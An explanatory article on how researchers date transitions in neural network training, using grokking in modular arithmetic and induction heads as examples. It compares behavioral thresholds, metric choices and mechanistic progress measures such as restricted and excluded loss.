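# What counts as ground truth for a neural network training transition

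## What does it mean to put a date on a change during training?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called weights. At each training step, the computer runs the network on some examples, computes a loss (a number that grows as the network's answers get worse) and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. A run may take thousands or millions of steps, and for most of that time the network behaves almost exactly as it did a hundred steps earlier. Occasionally, though, the network begins to correctly answer questions it had always gotten wrong, or a new internal mechanism forms within a small part of the run. A transition is a comparatively fast change of this sort, in what a network does or in how it computes, between two slower periods of training.

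Researchers have proposed many methods for finding transitions, including some that are supposed to predict them. To test such a method, we need to know when the transition happened, and determining that requires a decision as well as a measurement.

Researchers follow a training run through checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at intervals. They train the network on one part of the data, the training set, and never on the other, the test set. Training loss measures how well the network fits familiar examples, and test loss measures how well it copes with new ones. Accuracy, the share of answers that are right, is a coarser measure than loss. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) points out that the probability a network gives to the right answer can climb from 0.01 to 0.45 on every test example while accuracy stays at zero, as long as some wrong answer still ranks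 higher.

Other measurements are taken inside the network. Its activations are the intermediate values it computes on the way to an answer, and a circuit is a set of weights and activations that together perform an identifiable computation. To check that a supposed circuit performs that computation, researchers ablate it, which means deleting it or overwriting its output with zeros, and see whether performance collapses.

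### Two running examples

The first example is grokking, in which a network generalizes to unseen examples long after it has fitted its training data. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained small transformers (the architecture behind today's language models) on arithmetic tables with some entries held back. On division modulo 97, training accuracy came close to perfect in under 1,000 steps. Test accuracy barely moved until about step 100,000 and came close to perfect only near step 1,000,000. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, reverse-engineered a one-layer transformer that adds two numbers and gives the remainder after division by 113. It trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, fitted them quickly, and generalized after around 10,000 epochs (full passes through the training set, each a single step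 in this experiment). The circuit they found turns each number into angles on a circle, at five different frequencies, and adds the angles using trigonometric identities. Removing those frequencies cut performance to chance, while removing the other 95% slightly improved it.

The second example comes from language models. An attention head is a transformer component that lets the network use earlier parts of a text. An induction head is an attention head that continues repeated sequences. If B followed A earlier and A has just appeared again, the head finds the earlier A and copies B. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, found that these heads form in a narrow window, after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of training text. In the same window, the networks became better at using a long context. The gap between the loss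 on the 50th token of a passage and the lower loss on the 500th grew from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4 (a nat is the unit of loss under natural logarithms). Networks with a single layer formed no induction heads and improved little. Olsson and colleagues chose the limits of the window from the derivative of this loss gap, so strictly speaking the window dates a change in behavior that accompanied the formation of induction heads.

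Both events are called "phase transitions", a term with several meanings. Often it means only an S-shaped curve. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2023) uses it interchangeably with "breakthrough", "break" and "emergence". *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies it to any qualitative shift in behavior or representation, without assuming that the shift is discontinuous. Others use it in a stricter sense, closer to physics, in which the change must become sharp in an appropriate limit. Usage varies so much that *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition* (2026) proposes sorting the grokking literature by the kind of transition each work claims and the diagnostics behind the claim. An S-shaped curve is visible in a plot, but the stricter senses are claims about why the plot has that shape, and they need separate evidence.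 A paper should therefore state which sense it is using, including when it cites another paper's phase transition, or use the plain word "transition", which doesn't imply the physics.

### Onset, midpoint and completion

Take any signal m(t) that sits near a baseline m₀ before the transition and near a plateau m₁ after it. The fraction of the change that the signal has covered by step t is

(m(t) − m₀) / (m₁ − m₀)

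and t_f is the first step at which this fraction reaches f. The onset is t₁₀, the step at which the signal has covered 10% of its change. The midpoint is t₅₀ and the completion t₉₀. The formula also works for a falling signal such as test loss, because numerator and denominator are then both negative. For addition modulo 113, a network that guesses is right once in 113 tries, so m₀ is 0.9% and m₁ is 100%. The onset then comes at an accuracy of 10.8%, the midpoint at 50.4% and the completion at 90.1%.

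Statisticians have a similar convention for gradual changes of slope. *Population-average trajectories and slopes in smooth random changepoint mixed models* (2026) gives the width of such a change as the time it takes to go from 10% to 90% complete. In the paper's model, this time is about 2.56/κ, where κ is the sharpness of the change.

Other ways to pick a date from the same curve are to take the point of steepest slope, the point of greatest acceleration (where the curve bends upward most sharply), or the first crossing of some fixed level. We can see how much the choice matters with an idealized logistic curve, the standard symmetrical S, that rises from 0 to 100% and takes 1,000 steps to get from 10% to 90%.

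| Dating rule | Height of the curve | Steps from the midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Onset, t₁₀ | 10% | −500 |
| Greatest acceleration | 21% | −300 |
| Midpoint, t₅₀, and steepest slope | 50% | 0 |
| Completion, t₉₀ | 90% | +500 |
| First crossing of 95% | 95% | +670 |
| First crossing of 99% | 99% | +1,046 |

Papers use the word "onset" for several of these rows. *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* (Mehendale and Chopra, 2026) defines the grokking onset as the first step at which test accuracy reaches 95%, which on the curve above comes after the completion. In the paper's simpler architecture, a network with one hidden layer, test accuracy was still below 5% at step 8,000, averaged 37% at step 10,000 and reached 95% at about step 12,600. The 10% rule would place the onset between steps 8,000 and 10,000, at least 2,600 steps earlier than the paper's definition does.

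The same paper defines a second onset, for compression, as the first step at which the effective rank of a weight matrix (roughly, the number of independent directions it uses) drops below 99% of its running maximum. This happens around step 19,000. Effective rank falls by only about 10% over the whole run, so a 1% drop is about a tenth of the change. The compression onset is therefore near the beginning of its curve, while the paper's first onset is near the end of its curve.

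Chen and colleagues studied how a language model acquires grammar, and their "structure onset" and "capabilities onset" follow yet another rule. For a signal f they take the step t that maximizes

[f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)]

which is the slope just after t minus the slope just before it, up to a constant factor. That is greatest acceleration. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, describe it as "the sharpest slope", a different point on the curve, which shows how easily the rules get mixed up. Their own method fits three joined straight lines to the curve, for the flat start, the rise and the plateau, and takes the first joint as the date.

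Fixed levels have their own difficulty, because someone has to choose the level. Zhao notes that moving the threshold from 0.95 to 0.99 can change the reported delay between fitting and generalizing. On the idealized curve, that move makes a difference of nearly 400 steps.

All of these rules rely on a signal with little noise and a clear plateau. Real signals are noisy, so a single lucky evaluation can cross a threshold early. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) therefore requires a test accuracy of at least 98% in three consecutive evaluations. A signal may also fail to plateau. Effective rank in Mehendale and Chopra's one-hidden-layer networks kept falling late into the run, so its m₁ and completion both depend partly on when they stopped training.

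A date also cannot be more precise than the spacing of the checkpoints. Olsson and colleagues had checkpoints from only 15 points in time for their large models, and they say this weakens their evidence that the two changes coincide. Aoyama and colleagues could not use the public OLMo language models for this purpose because the earliest available checkpoint came after 4 billion tokens of training, when induction heads had probably already formed.

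Which of two runs reaches a transition first can depend on whether time is measured in training steps or tokens. Aoyama and colleagues found that with smaller batches (fewer examples per step), induction heads form after more steps but fewer tokens.

### Three kinds of criterion

A dating rule still has to be applied to a signal. The criterion is the full rule for deciding when a transition counts as having happened, and criteria differ most in where their signal comes from.

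A behavioral criterion uses only the network's outputs, so it requires no theory of how the network works internally. Examples are test accuracy on modular addition and the loss gap between the 500th and the 50th token.

A mechanistic criterion uses weights and activations. Examples include how strongly an attention head attends to the token that induction would select, and the restricted and excluded losses that Nanda and colleagues computed by ablating frequencies. Researchers must first identify the mechanism, usually in the fully trained network.

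An analytic criterion dates a change with a formula, which is possible when a network is so simple that the equations of its training can be solved exactly. The usual case is the deep linear network, a stack of layers with no nonlinear operation between them. As Barez and colleagues recount, these networks take different lengths of time to learn different patterns in the data.

These criteria can give different dates for the same run. Barez and colleagues warn that behavioral and internal transitions may happen at different times and differ in how abrupt they are. In grokking, their example, the generalizing circuit develops while the network still relies on memorization, and test accuracy jumps only later.

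### What a reference date is for

A detector is a method that takes training signals and outputs a time for a transition. The signal can be simple, like the loss curve, or more elaborate, like the local learning coefficient, an estimate of how degenerate the loss surface is around the current weights. Scoring a detector requires a reference date, the training step that counts as the true time of the transition. Papers usually call this ground truth.

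The timing error is the number of steps between the detector's alarm and the reference date. The lead is the number of steps by which the alarm comes before that date, and a miss is a transition with no alarm close enough to count. None of these can be calculated without a reference date, though one can still plot the alarm next to an accuracy curve and see whether the two look close.

Scoring a detector also requires negative runs, training runs in which the transition never happens, because a detector that always raises an alarm will never miss a transition. *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions* (2026) accordingly reports its detector's false alarms alongside its lead time. Mehendale and Chopra show that a measure of how periodic the hidden units are rises before grokking, but they reject it as a warning signal because it also rises in every network that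 never groks. Identifying negative runs also requires a criterion. Mehendale and Chopra count a run as negative if its test accuracy did not reach 95% within the training budget, which was 25,000 steps for their main transformer runs.

The choice of reference date can determine whether a detector counts as early or late. Suppose a detector raises its alarm exactly at the point of greatest acceleration on the idealized curve above. It is 200 steps late relative to the onset, 300 steps early relative to the midpoint, and 970 steps early relative to the first crossing of 95%, which Mehendale and Chopra call the onset.

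## When has the model changed, judged by its behavior?

Researchers who date a transition by behavior choose a task, a metric that turns the network's answers into a number, a threshold for that number, and a rule for noisy readings. In grokking research, the task and metric are nearly settled, since most papers measure accuracy on the held-out entries of an arithmetic table, but the thresholds and noise rules still vary. None of the four choices is settled for language models.

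### Where the usual thresholds fall

Take a constructed run in which test accuracy follows a logistic curve with its midpoint at step 10,000 and a scale of 500 steps:

accuracy(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(t − 10,000)/500))

Accuracy reaches p at step 10,000 + 500 ln(p/(1 − p)). It passes 5% at about step 8,530, 10% at about 8,900 and 90% at about 11,100.

The 95% rule that Mehendale and Chopra use is common. Hampton, Khan and Khan (2026), in *Dissecting Geometric Constraints in Grokking*, apply it to 960 runs on modular arithmetic. *Dead-Direction Conditioners* (2026) uses 90% and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) uses 98%. *The Active Ingredient in Muon's Grokking* (2026), a comparison of optimizers (the procedures that turn gradients into weight updates), reports two dates for each run: the step at which accuracy first crosses 95%, and the step from which it stays at 95% or more until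 training ends.

| Source | Threshold | Noise rule | Step on the example curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Dead-Direction Conditioners* | 90% | First crossing | 11,100 |
| Mehendale and Chopra | 95% | First crossing | 11,470 |
| Hampton and colleagues | Above 95% | First crossing | 11,470 |
| *The Active Ingredient in Muon's Grokking* | 95% | First crossing; also sustained to the end | 11,470 for both |
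| *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* | 98% | First crossing | 11,950 |
| *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* | 98% | Three evaluations in a row | 11,950, counting from the first of the three |
| *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions* | 99% | First crossing | 12,300 |

Every date in the table falls when the change is complete or later, and even the earliest comes about 2,570 steps after accuracy passed 5%. A high threshold is a sensible way to decide whether a run grokked at all, because a run at 99% has plainly grokked, while a run at 30% may stall there. But it is a poor way to decide when the change began. Mehendale and Chopra call everything before the 95% crossing "before generalization", which includes nearly all of the rise in accuracy.

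*On Grokking and the Dynamics of Generalization* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which each test example has its own crossing time, the step at which the network starts to get that example right. Accuracy at step t is the share of examples whose crossing time has passed, so the 95% rule picks out the step when only the slowest 5% of examples remain. In the same model, the average loss falls smoothly throughout, and accuracy jumps because many crossing times lie close together.

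### Runs that cross the threshold and fall back

The noise rule makes no difference on a smooth curve, but in practice accuracy can cross a threshold and then drop back below it. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* requires three consecutive evaluations that meet the threshold because, at high learning rates (large updates), accuracy kept swinging above and below 98%.

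Hampton and colleagues trained 100 networks for a full 50,000 epochs, so they could see what happened after each network first crossed 95%. All 25 of their ordinary two-layer transformers crossed it, and 22 later fell back to 95% or lower at least once. Another 25 two-layer networks used a modified design called Sphere+Fourier, which keeps internal vectors at a fixed length and starts training from sine and cosine features. These networks crossed 95% after 1,608 epochs on average, compared with 18,368 for the ordinary ones, and only seven relapsed. But 20 of them were above 95% at the end, compared with 23 of the ordinary networks. Sphere+Fourier therefore did better on first crossing but slightly worse on the final count. Hampton and colleagues had chosen first crossing as their measure in advance and examined the relapses only after seeing the results, so the reversal needs to be tested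 in a new experiment.

Relapses also occur in other experiments. *Post-Grokking Collapse at the Representation-Readout Interface in Muon-Trained Transformers* (2026) tested nine configurations of the optimizer Muon, and all nine lost test accuracy after grokking. So did four of the seven configurations that grokked with AdamW, the more common optimizer. *The Active Ingredient in Muon's Grokking* warns that a first-crossing rule favors optimizers that reach the threshold and then oscillate away from it, and that the ranking of optimizers by speed can reverse under the sustained rule.

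The sustained rule also has a drawback, because its date depends on when training stops. Suppose a run crosses 95% at step 2,000 and dips once at step 49,000. The date is step 2,000 if training stops at step 40,000, but later than step 49,000 if training stops at step 50,000. Requiring a fixed number of good evaluations avoids this problem but ignores later relapses. One can also fit a smooth curve to all the readings and take the date from the fit, an approach that Truong (2026), in *At-Grok Is Not Converged*, credits to Miller and colleagues.

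### The same network under another metric

Suppose each answer in the constructed run is five tokens long, the logistic curve gives the chance of getting any one token right, and the tokens are right or wrong independently. Exact match, the share of answers with all five tokens right, is then the per-token accuracy raised to the fifth power. At step 10,000, per-token accuracy is 50%, but exact match is only 1 in 32. Exact match reaches 50% at about step 10,950, when per-token accuracy is 87%.

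| Metric | Onset (10%) | Midpoint (50%) | Completion (90%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-token accuracy | 8,900 | 10,000 | 11,100 |
| Exact match, five tokens | 10,270 | 10,950 | 11,920 |

Both rows describe the same network. When measured by exact match, the rise starts almost 1,400 steps later and takes a quarter less time, so the change looks more abrupt.

The same threshold can therefore be stricter on one task than on another. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* applies its 98% rule to two language-like tasks. It measures accuracy per token when the network tracks how deeply brackets are nested, but per whole sequence when the network turns commands such as "jump twice" into a series of actions. These sequences can be 13 actions long. If errors are independent, a network needs to get 99.8% of single actions right to produce 98% of the longest sequences correctly.

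Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, built on this arithmetic a general argument about emergent abilities, which seem absent in small language models and appear suddenly in larger ones. They proposed that per-token performance improves smoothly with model size and that researchers make the improvement look abrupt by scoring it with a nonlinear or all-or-nothing metric. Their curves plot performance against model size, not training time, but the metric distorts both kinds of curve in the same way.

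Schaeffer and colleagues tested whether sudden improvement depends on the metric, using arithmetic problems and OpenAI's GPT-3 family of models. The ability to produce four- and five-digit answers seemed to appear suddenly when they scored the models by accuracy. The improvement became smooth when they rescored the same outputs by the number of tokens that needed correcting. They also generated more test questions and found that the small models, which had seemed to score zero, scored above chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tests, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two metrics, exact match and a multiple-choice grade that gives full credit if the right option ranks first and none otherwise.

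The number of test questions also affects the date assigned to a transition. With 100 questions, the smallest score above zero is 1%. In the constructed run, exact match passes 1% at about step 9,790, when the network already gets 40% of single tokens right. Until then, the network will usually score zero on a test of that size.

A threshold can create a plateau that the loss does not have. *To Grok Grokking* (2026) studies ridge regression, in which a linear model predicts numbers and is penalized for large weights. These predictions vary in how accurate they are, so none is simply right or wrong. When the paper counts a prediction as correct if its squared error is below a fixed limit, the familiar flat stretch of grokking appears. The paper plots the loss from the same simulation for comparison.

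Not every transition is an artifact of the metric. In the constructed run, per-token accuracy climbs from 5% to 95% in under 3,000 steps, and scoring by exact match only shifts and sharpens that rise.

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, replied to Schaeffer and colleagues with evidence from training runs. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion weights and tested them about every 43 billion tokens. On MMLU, a four-option exam, accuracy stayed near 25%, the level of guessing, until the loss on the training text fell to about 2.2, and then it climbed. The bend in the curve remained when they used a continuous metric, the probability that a model gave to the right option. On RACE, a multiple-choice reading exam, accuracy rose from the beginning. Both tests use the same all-or-nothing scoring, so the scoring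 cannot fully explain why accuracy on MMLU was flat at first.

Their results are less clear under a third metric, the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the right answer, so lower is better. It improved markedly below the same kind of threshold, but it had also been improving before. Du and colleagues argue that a better Brier score does not always mean progress on the task, and a simple calculation supports this. A model that assigns 100% probability to one random option out of four has an average Brier score of 1.5. A model that gives each option 25% scores 0.75, although it is no better at picking the right answer. Their evidence supports a behavioral onset on MMLU, but it is weaker evidence of a fast transition because the later climb was gradual and the checkpoints were far apart.

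Other replies also rely on continuous measurements. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports breaks that occur together in several of them, including word length and vocabulary. Barez and colleagues conclude that the choice of metric explains some reported cases but not all, since researchers have also seen sharp changes in continuous metrics and in the losses on single examples. It is sensible to publish a continuous curve beside the thresholded one. The exact-match date still matters to anyone who needs the whole answer to be right, but researchers should name the metric when they report it.

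### Fixed and relative thresholds

A threshold can be fixed, such as 80% accuracy, or relative, meaning a fraction of the best score the model being tested reaches. The two are nearly the same in grokking, because every successful run ends close to 100%. Language models reach different final scores on different tasks, so the choice between thresholds can change a paper's main conclusion.

In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked whether different models acquire skills in the same order. They scored models by exact match on 91 tasks. Fifty-three are simple, such as copying a string, forming a plural or naming a country's capital. The other 38 combine simple operations, such as putting a verb in its "-ing" form and then writing it in capitals. The nine models they list have between 410 million and 13 billion weights and come from four public families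 (OLMo-2, OLMo-3, LLM360 and Pythia). For each model, they took about 20 checkpoints from at most the first trillion tokens of training. They give the spacing as roughly 20 billion tokens, although 20 checkpoints spread evenly over a trillion tokens would be 50 billion apart.

A skill emerges under their fixed rule at the first checkpoint where accuracy exceeds a set level, and under their relative rule at the first checkpoint where it reaches a set fraction of the model's best score on that task. They then compared the order in which skills emerged in each pair of models by rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. With a fixed threshold of 80%, the mean correlation across 45 pairs was .81, and the lowest was .64. These pairs include a tenth model, a Pythia with 2.8 billion weights. An appendix compares four rules on the 36 pairs from nine models.

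| Rule | Mean correlation | Lowest pair | Highest pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, 50% accuracy | .860 | .597 | .955 |
| Fixed, 80% accuracy at three checkpoints in a row | .790 | .599 | .961 |
| Relative, 50% of the model's best | .528 | .085 | .866 |
| Relative, 80% of the model's best | .500 | .077 | .773 |

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the consistent order holds only under fixed thresholds. They suggest that relative thresholds fail because models differ in strength. A weak model may reach a fraction of its low maximum early, without real competence, while a stronger model may never meet the same criterion. The claim about stronger models cannot be right as worded, since any model has reached half of its best score by the time it reaches that score. The claim about weak models is plausible, and the pairwise correlations in the appendix allow a rough test of it.

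Differences in strength seem to explain only part of the drop. If they explained all of it, correlations should fall much less between models of equal size. Four of the nine models have 7 billion weights, which gives six pairs. With thresholds at 50%, the mean correlation for these pairs falls from .92 under the fixed rule to .61 under the relative one. For the other 30 pairs it falls only slightly more, from .85 to .51. Equal size helps more with thresholds at 80%, where the six pairs fall from .87 to .67 and the others from .77 to .47. But the largest of the three Pythia models has about 30 times as many weights as the smallest, and at 50% their mean correlation falls only from .88 to .81. Size is an imperfect stand-in for strength, however, and the Pythia models may resemble each other in skill more than in size.

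Another likely contributor is the treatment of tasks that a model never learns. Under the fixed rule, Liu and colleagues give all of these the same date, just after the end of the training window, so two models that fail the same tasks get identical dates for them. If two models fail the same 30 of the 91 tasks and learn the other 61 in unrelated orders, their expected rank correlation is still about .69. The suite does contain such tasks. A dozen require an answer spelled backwards, and Liu and colleagues note that scores on combinations with reversal usually stayed at zero throughout training.

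Under the relative rule, the same failures can produce arbitrary dates. If a model gets one of 178 backwards words right at a single checkpoint, that is its best score, and the skill "emerges" there. The rule also doesn't correct for guessing. On five-option questions, guessing scores 20%, so a model whose best score is 40% can reach half its best before learning anything.

The .81 correlation is therefore good evidence that the same tasks are easy, hard or out of reach for different models. It is weaker evidence about the order in which models learn the tasks they master. Recomputing both kinds of correlation on only the tasks that both models master would separate similarity in learning order from similarity in which tasks are within reach.

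Relative thresholds have also failed because of outliers. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) at first dated events by the step at which a signal reached 50% of its maximum in that run. Outliers made this rule fail twice, once in grokking experiments and once in a public Pythia model, where a stray value late in training raised the maximum. For example, if a signal levels off at 10 but has a single reading of 25, the threshold is 12.5, which the signal reaches only at the outlier, perhaps long after the real change. Howe switched to fixed criteria. For small language models, the event is now the first time that their advantage in predicting repeated text is at least 2 nats in two consecutive evaluations.

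Onset, midpoint and completion are also relative dates because they depend on a signal's own plateau, though subtracting the baseline corrects for guessing. When a language model's score is still rising at the last checkpoint, a fixed threshold above chance is safer.

### A date is really an interval

Researchers see a network's behavior only at checkpoints. If accuracy is below the threshold at one checkpoint and above it at the next, it crossed the threshold somewhere in between. Researchers usually report the later checkpoint, which is the end of that interval. They may also have missed a brief crossing between two earlier checkpoints.

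The interval between evaluations can be wide compared with the date of the change. Hampton and colleagues evaluated their networks every 200 epochs, and the 25 one-layer Sphere+Fourier networks in their 100-run experiment crossed 95% after 768 epochs on average, so they do not read much into small differences among fast designs. Liu and colleagues have 91 tasks but only about 20 possible dates, so some tasks must tie, and the data do not show the order of tied tasks.

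The available checkpoints of public language models are often too far apart to date a transition precisely. Howe measured how much better OLMo-2 predicts repeated random text than new random text. The model showed no advantage at 1 billion tokens, but by the next available checkpoint, at 21 billion, the advantage exceeded the 2-nat criterion, so the transition could have happened anywhere in between. Five Pythia models all made the jump between about 1.07 and 2.1 billion tokens. Howe describes them as changing at the same token count, but the checkpoints show only that they changed in the same interval, so one model could have taken nearly twice as many tokens as another.

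For a run that never crosses the threshold, the interval has no upper end. Only 8 of the 25 ordinary one-layer networks that Hampton and colleagues trained crossed 95% within 50,000 epochs. Those eight crossed at epoch 37,350 on average. Counting the other 17 as 50,000 raises the mean to 45,952, which is still too low because those networks would have needed longer. A mean date should therefore come with the number of runs it includes.

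A detector's lead is also known only as a range. If the alarm comes at step 8,000 and the crossing lies between steps 10,000 and 12,000, the lead is between 2,000 and 4,000 steps. Quoting only the later checkpoint credits the detector with the longest lead in that range.

### The case for behavior as the standard, and its limits

Users see only a network's outputs. The natural way to decide when a model became able to write working code or give dangerous instructions is to test whether it can, and a change inside the network matters for this question because of its effect on those outputs. Researchers can apply the same test to networks with different architectures, or to one whose circuits nobody has identified.

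Judging a network by its behavior can miss internal changes that leave its answers the same. Truong trained small networks on modular arithmetic far past the point where they generalized. In one of them, the effective rank of the embedding (the matrix that turns input symbols into vectors) was about 48 at the grokking step and fell to about 12 with further training. In the networks that generalized fully, this compression came at least 10,000 steps after accuracy rose.

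A finer behavioral metric would detect some changes that accuracy misses. In Mehendale and Chopra's one-hidden-layer networks, for example, the gap between the scores of the right answer and the highest-scoring wrong answer kept growing after accuracy reached 100%. But two networks can compute identical outputs in different ways, and no test of outputs can tell them apart. A falling rank doesn't show that the computation has changed either, since the network might be carrying out the same computation with fewer directions. Researchers have to identify the computation to find out whether it has changed.

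## When has it changed, judged by the mechanism inside?

To date a change by its mechanism, researchers work out how the finished network computes its answers, then measure how much of that computation was already present at each saved checkpoint. Nanda and colleagues introduced this method in January 2023, using a network trained on addition modulo 113. From the circuit they had reverse-engineered, they derived progress measures, which track gradual movement toward a solution while ordinary performance still looks flat. Other researchers had already proposed such measures but had derived them from theory.

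### Addition on a circle

The network receives two numbers, a and b, and gives each of the 113 possible answers a score, called a logit. Its answer is the one with the highest logit. It has to learn, for example, that 60 + 70 is 17, because 130 leaves a remainder of 17 when divided by 113.

The circuit does this with angles. For a given frequency k, it places each number x at the angle w_k·x, where w_k = 2πk/113. Counting up by 113 makes exactly k full turns, so 130 and 17 land on the same point of the circle. The computation has four steps:

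1. The embedding turns a and b into the sines and cosines of their angles.
2. The attention heads and the layer of 512 hidden units after them combine these into the cosine and sine of the summed angle. They do so by multiplying the sines and cosines of the separate angles and adding or subtracting the products, as the standard formulas for the sum of two angles prescribe.
3. For each candidate answer c, the output weights compute cos(w_k(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is right.
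4. The output weights add up these cosines over five key frequencies, k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

One frequency would be enough in principle, but the right answer would score only slightly higher than some wrong ones. At frequency 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, while the right answer scores 1. At frequency 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.990, so its total across both frequencies is close to 0, compared with 2 for the right answer.

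Nanda and colleagues checked this account in several ways. A weighted sum of the predicted cosines explains 95% of the variation in the logits. Of the 512 hidden units, 433 respond almost entirely to a single frequency. The strongest evidence comes from ablation. Removing any one of the five key frequencies from the logits raises the loss considerably, while removing everything else lowers it by 70%, from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 7.2 × 10⁻⁸. They also found ten directions in the hidden layer, a sine and a cosine for each key frequency, that carry the result to the output. Deleting these ten directions raises the loss to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 (the natural logarithm of 113) of a network that gives every answer the same probability.

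Four more networks, trained from different random starting weights, learned the same algorithm with three or four frequencies each. The frequencies differed from network to network.

### Restricted and excluded loss

These ablations describe the end of training. Nanda and colleagues turned them into progress measures by applying them to every checkpoint:

1. Run the network on all 12,769 pairs and record the logits.
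2. Use a Fourier transform to rewrite the logits as a sum of waves in a and b. Each key frequency accounts for four of these terms, so there are 20 key terms in all.
3. For the restricted loss, keep the 20 key terms and a constant, and set all other terms to zero. For the excluded loss, set the key terms to zero and keep the rest.
4. Compute the loss from the altered logits, using only the training pairs for the excluded loss.

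Restricted loss measures how well the network would do using only the key frequencies, and excluded loss measures how well it would do without them. A memorized table should be spread thinly over all frequencies, so deleting the few key ones should hardly damage it but should severely damage the circuit. Excluded loss is best measured on the training pairs, because memorization helps only on those pairs.

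Together with the ordinary losses, these two curves divide the run into three phases.

| Phase | Epochs | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0 to 1,400 | Falls | Stays high | Stays high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Rises | Starts to fall | Stays high |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Levels off | Keeps falling | Drops suddenly |

Test accuracy rises at around epoch 10,000, early in cleanup. Nanda and colleagues conclude that the network has learned the general method well before its accuracy on new examples rises. During cleanup, the sum of the squared weights also falls sharply, and the weights become concentrated in fewer frequencies. They attribute this to weight decay, which constantly shrinks all weights during training. Once the circuit solves the task, the memorized table still takes up weight but contributes little, so weight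 decay removes it. Without weight decay or another form of regularization, the network never generalized.

### Two dates for a finished circuit

The date when the circuit is complete depends on which loss is used to define completion. Excluded loss levels off at epoch 9,400, while restricted loss stops falling up to 4,600 epochs later, a gap more than half as long as the circuit formation phase. Both curves come from the same ablation on the same run.

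Part of the gap arises because loss keeps falling after the answers are right. If the right answer's logit exceeds each of the other 112 by the same margin m, the loss is ln(1 + 112e^(−m)), which falls as m grows, while accuracy is 100% for any positive m.

| Margin | Accuracy | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 3.74 |
| 5 | 100% | 0.56 |
| 10 | 100% | 0.005 |
| 20 | 100% | 0.0000002 |

A circuit whose output only grows larger can keep lowering the restricted loss for a long time without computing anything new. Nanda and colleagues also plotted restricted accuracy, the share of correct answers when only the key frequencies are kept. This curve shows that the network could already generalize before it had removed the interfering components. Restricted accuracy is the better measure of when the circuit became good enough.

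When a loss curve counts as nearly complete also depends on the scale. Suppose restricted loss falls from the guessing level of 4.73 to 7 × 10⁻⁸. On a linear scale, 90% of the drop is complete at a loss of 0.47, which requires a margin of about 5. On a logarithmic scale, the 90% point is near 4 × 10⁻⁷, which requires a margin of about 19. Anyone who reports how complete a loss curve is should say which scale they used.

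Mehendale and Chopra measured restricted and excluded loss on training data in 29 transformers that learned addition modulo 97, with a checkpoint every 250 steps. On average, restricted loss was halfway through its fall 1,966 steps before test accuracy reached 95%, and excluded loss was halfway through its rise 1,026 steps before, about 940 steps after restricted loss. The timing of each midpoint varied between runs, with a standard deviation of about 650 steps.

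The two papers also interpret the rise in excluded loss differently. Nanda and colleagues use it to mark circuit formation, while Mehendale and Chopra take it as a sign that the network is shedding its memorizing components, which would make the rise part of cleanup. Shedding is probably not the whole explanation, because the loss rises too far. If the network lost its memorized table and nothing else remained, the logits without the key frequencies would be flat, and excluded loss would settle at the guessing level, 4.57 for 97 answers. In Mehendale and Chopra's networks, it averaged 4.8 at 3,000 steps before the 95% crossing and 16.6 at 500 steps before. A loss of 16.6 means that the remaining logits strongly favor wrong answers. One possible source is the circuit, which may produce unwanted waves at other frequencies that grow as it grows. In that case, excluded loss partly tracks the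 strength of the circuit, as Nanda and colleagues assumed.

Neither curve levels off cleanly in these networks, so any completion date depends on when training stops. After the 95% crossing, the average excluded loss fell to 14.0 and then rose to 18.4, while restricted loss fell to a minimum of 0.03 and then rose to 0.12.

### What a mechanistic date can mean

"The circuit formed at step t" can be a claim about the weights, what one part of the network could do on its own, what the network relies on, or what has happened to the old solution. Each claim is measured differently, and the measurements often place the change at different training steps.

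| Claim | Meaning | Measurement in modular addition |
|---|---|---|
| Presence | The structure exists in the weights or activations | Strength of the key frequencies in the embedding |
| Sufficiency | The structure could do the task alone | Restricted loss, or better, restricted accuracy |
| Dependence | The network's answers get worse without it | Excluded loss, or another ablation at that checkpoint |
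| Displacement | The older solution has gone | Gap between test loss and restricted loss; number of directions the output depends on |

Presence is the easiest to measure but the least informative. The embedding in Nanda and colleagues' finished network contains six frequencies of noticeable size, but later layers use only five of them much. Dating the circuit by the embedding alone would mean counting the sixth as part of it. Such structure can also appear in networks that never generalize. Zhao therefore recommends separate plots for how well a network's internal representation matches a known structure and for the circuit's causal strength, since test performance rises only once the structure is connected to the output.

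Sufficiency comes closest to the everyday sense of "the network has learned it", but it is tested on an altered network that did not occur during training, in which the researcher has deleted everything except the mechanism. During circuit formation, the key frequencies may be able to produce the right answer on their own while the rest of the network still outweighs their effect on the output.

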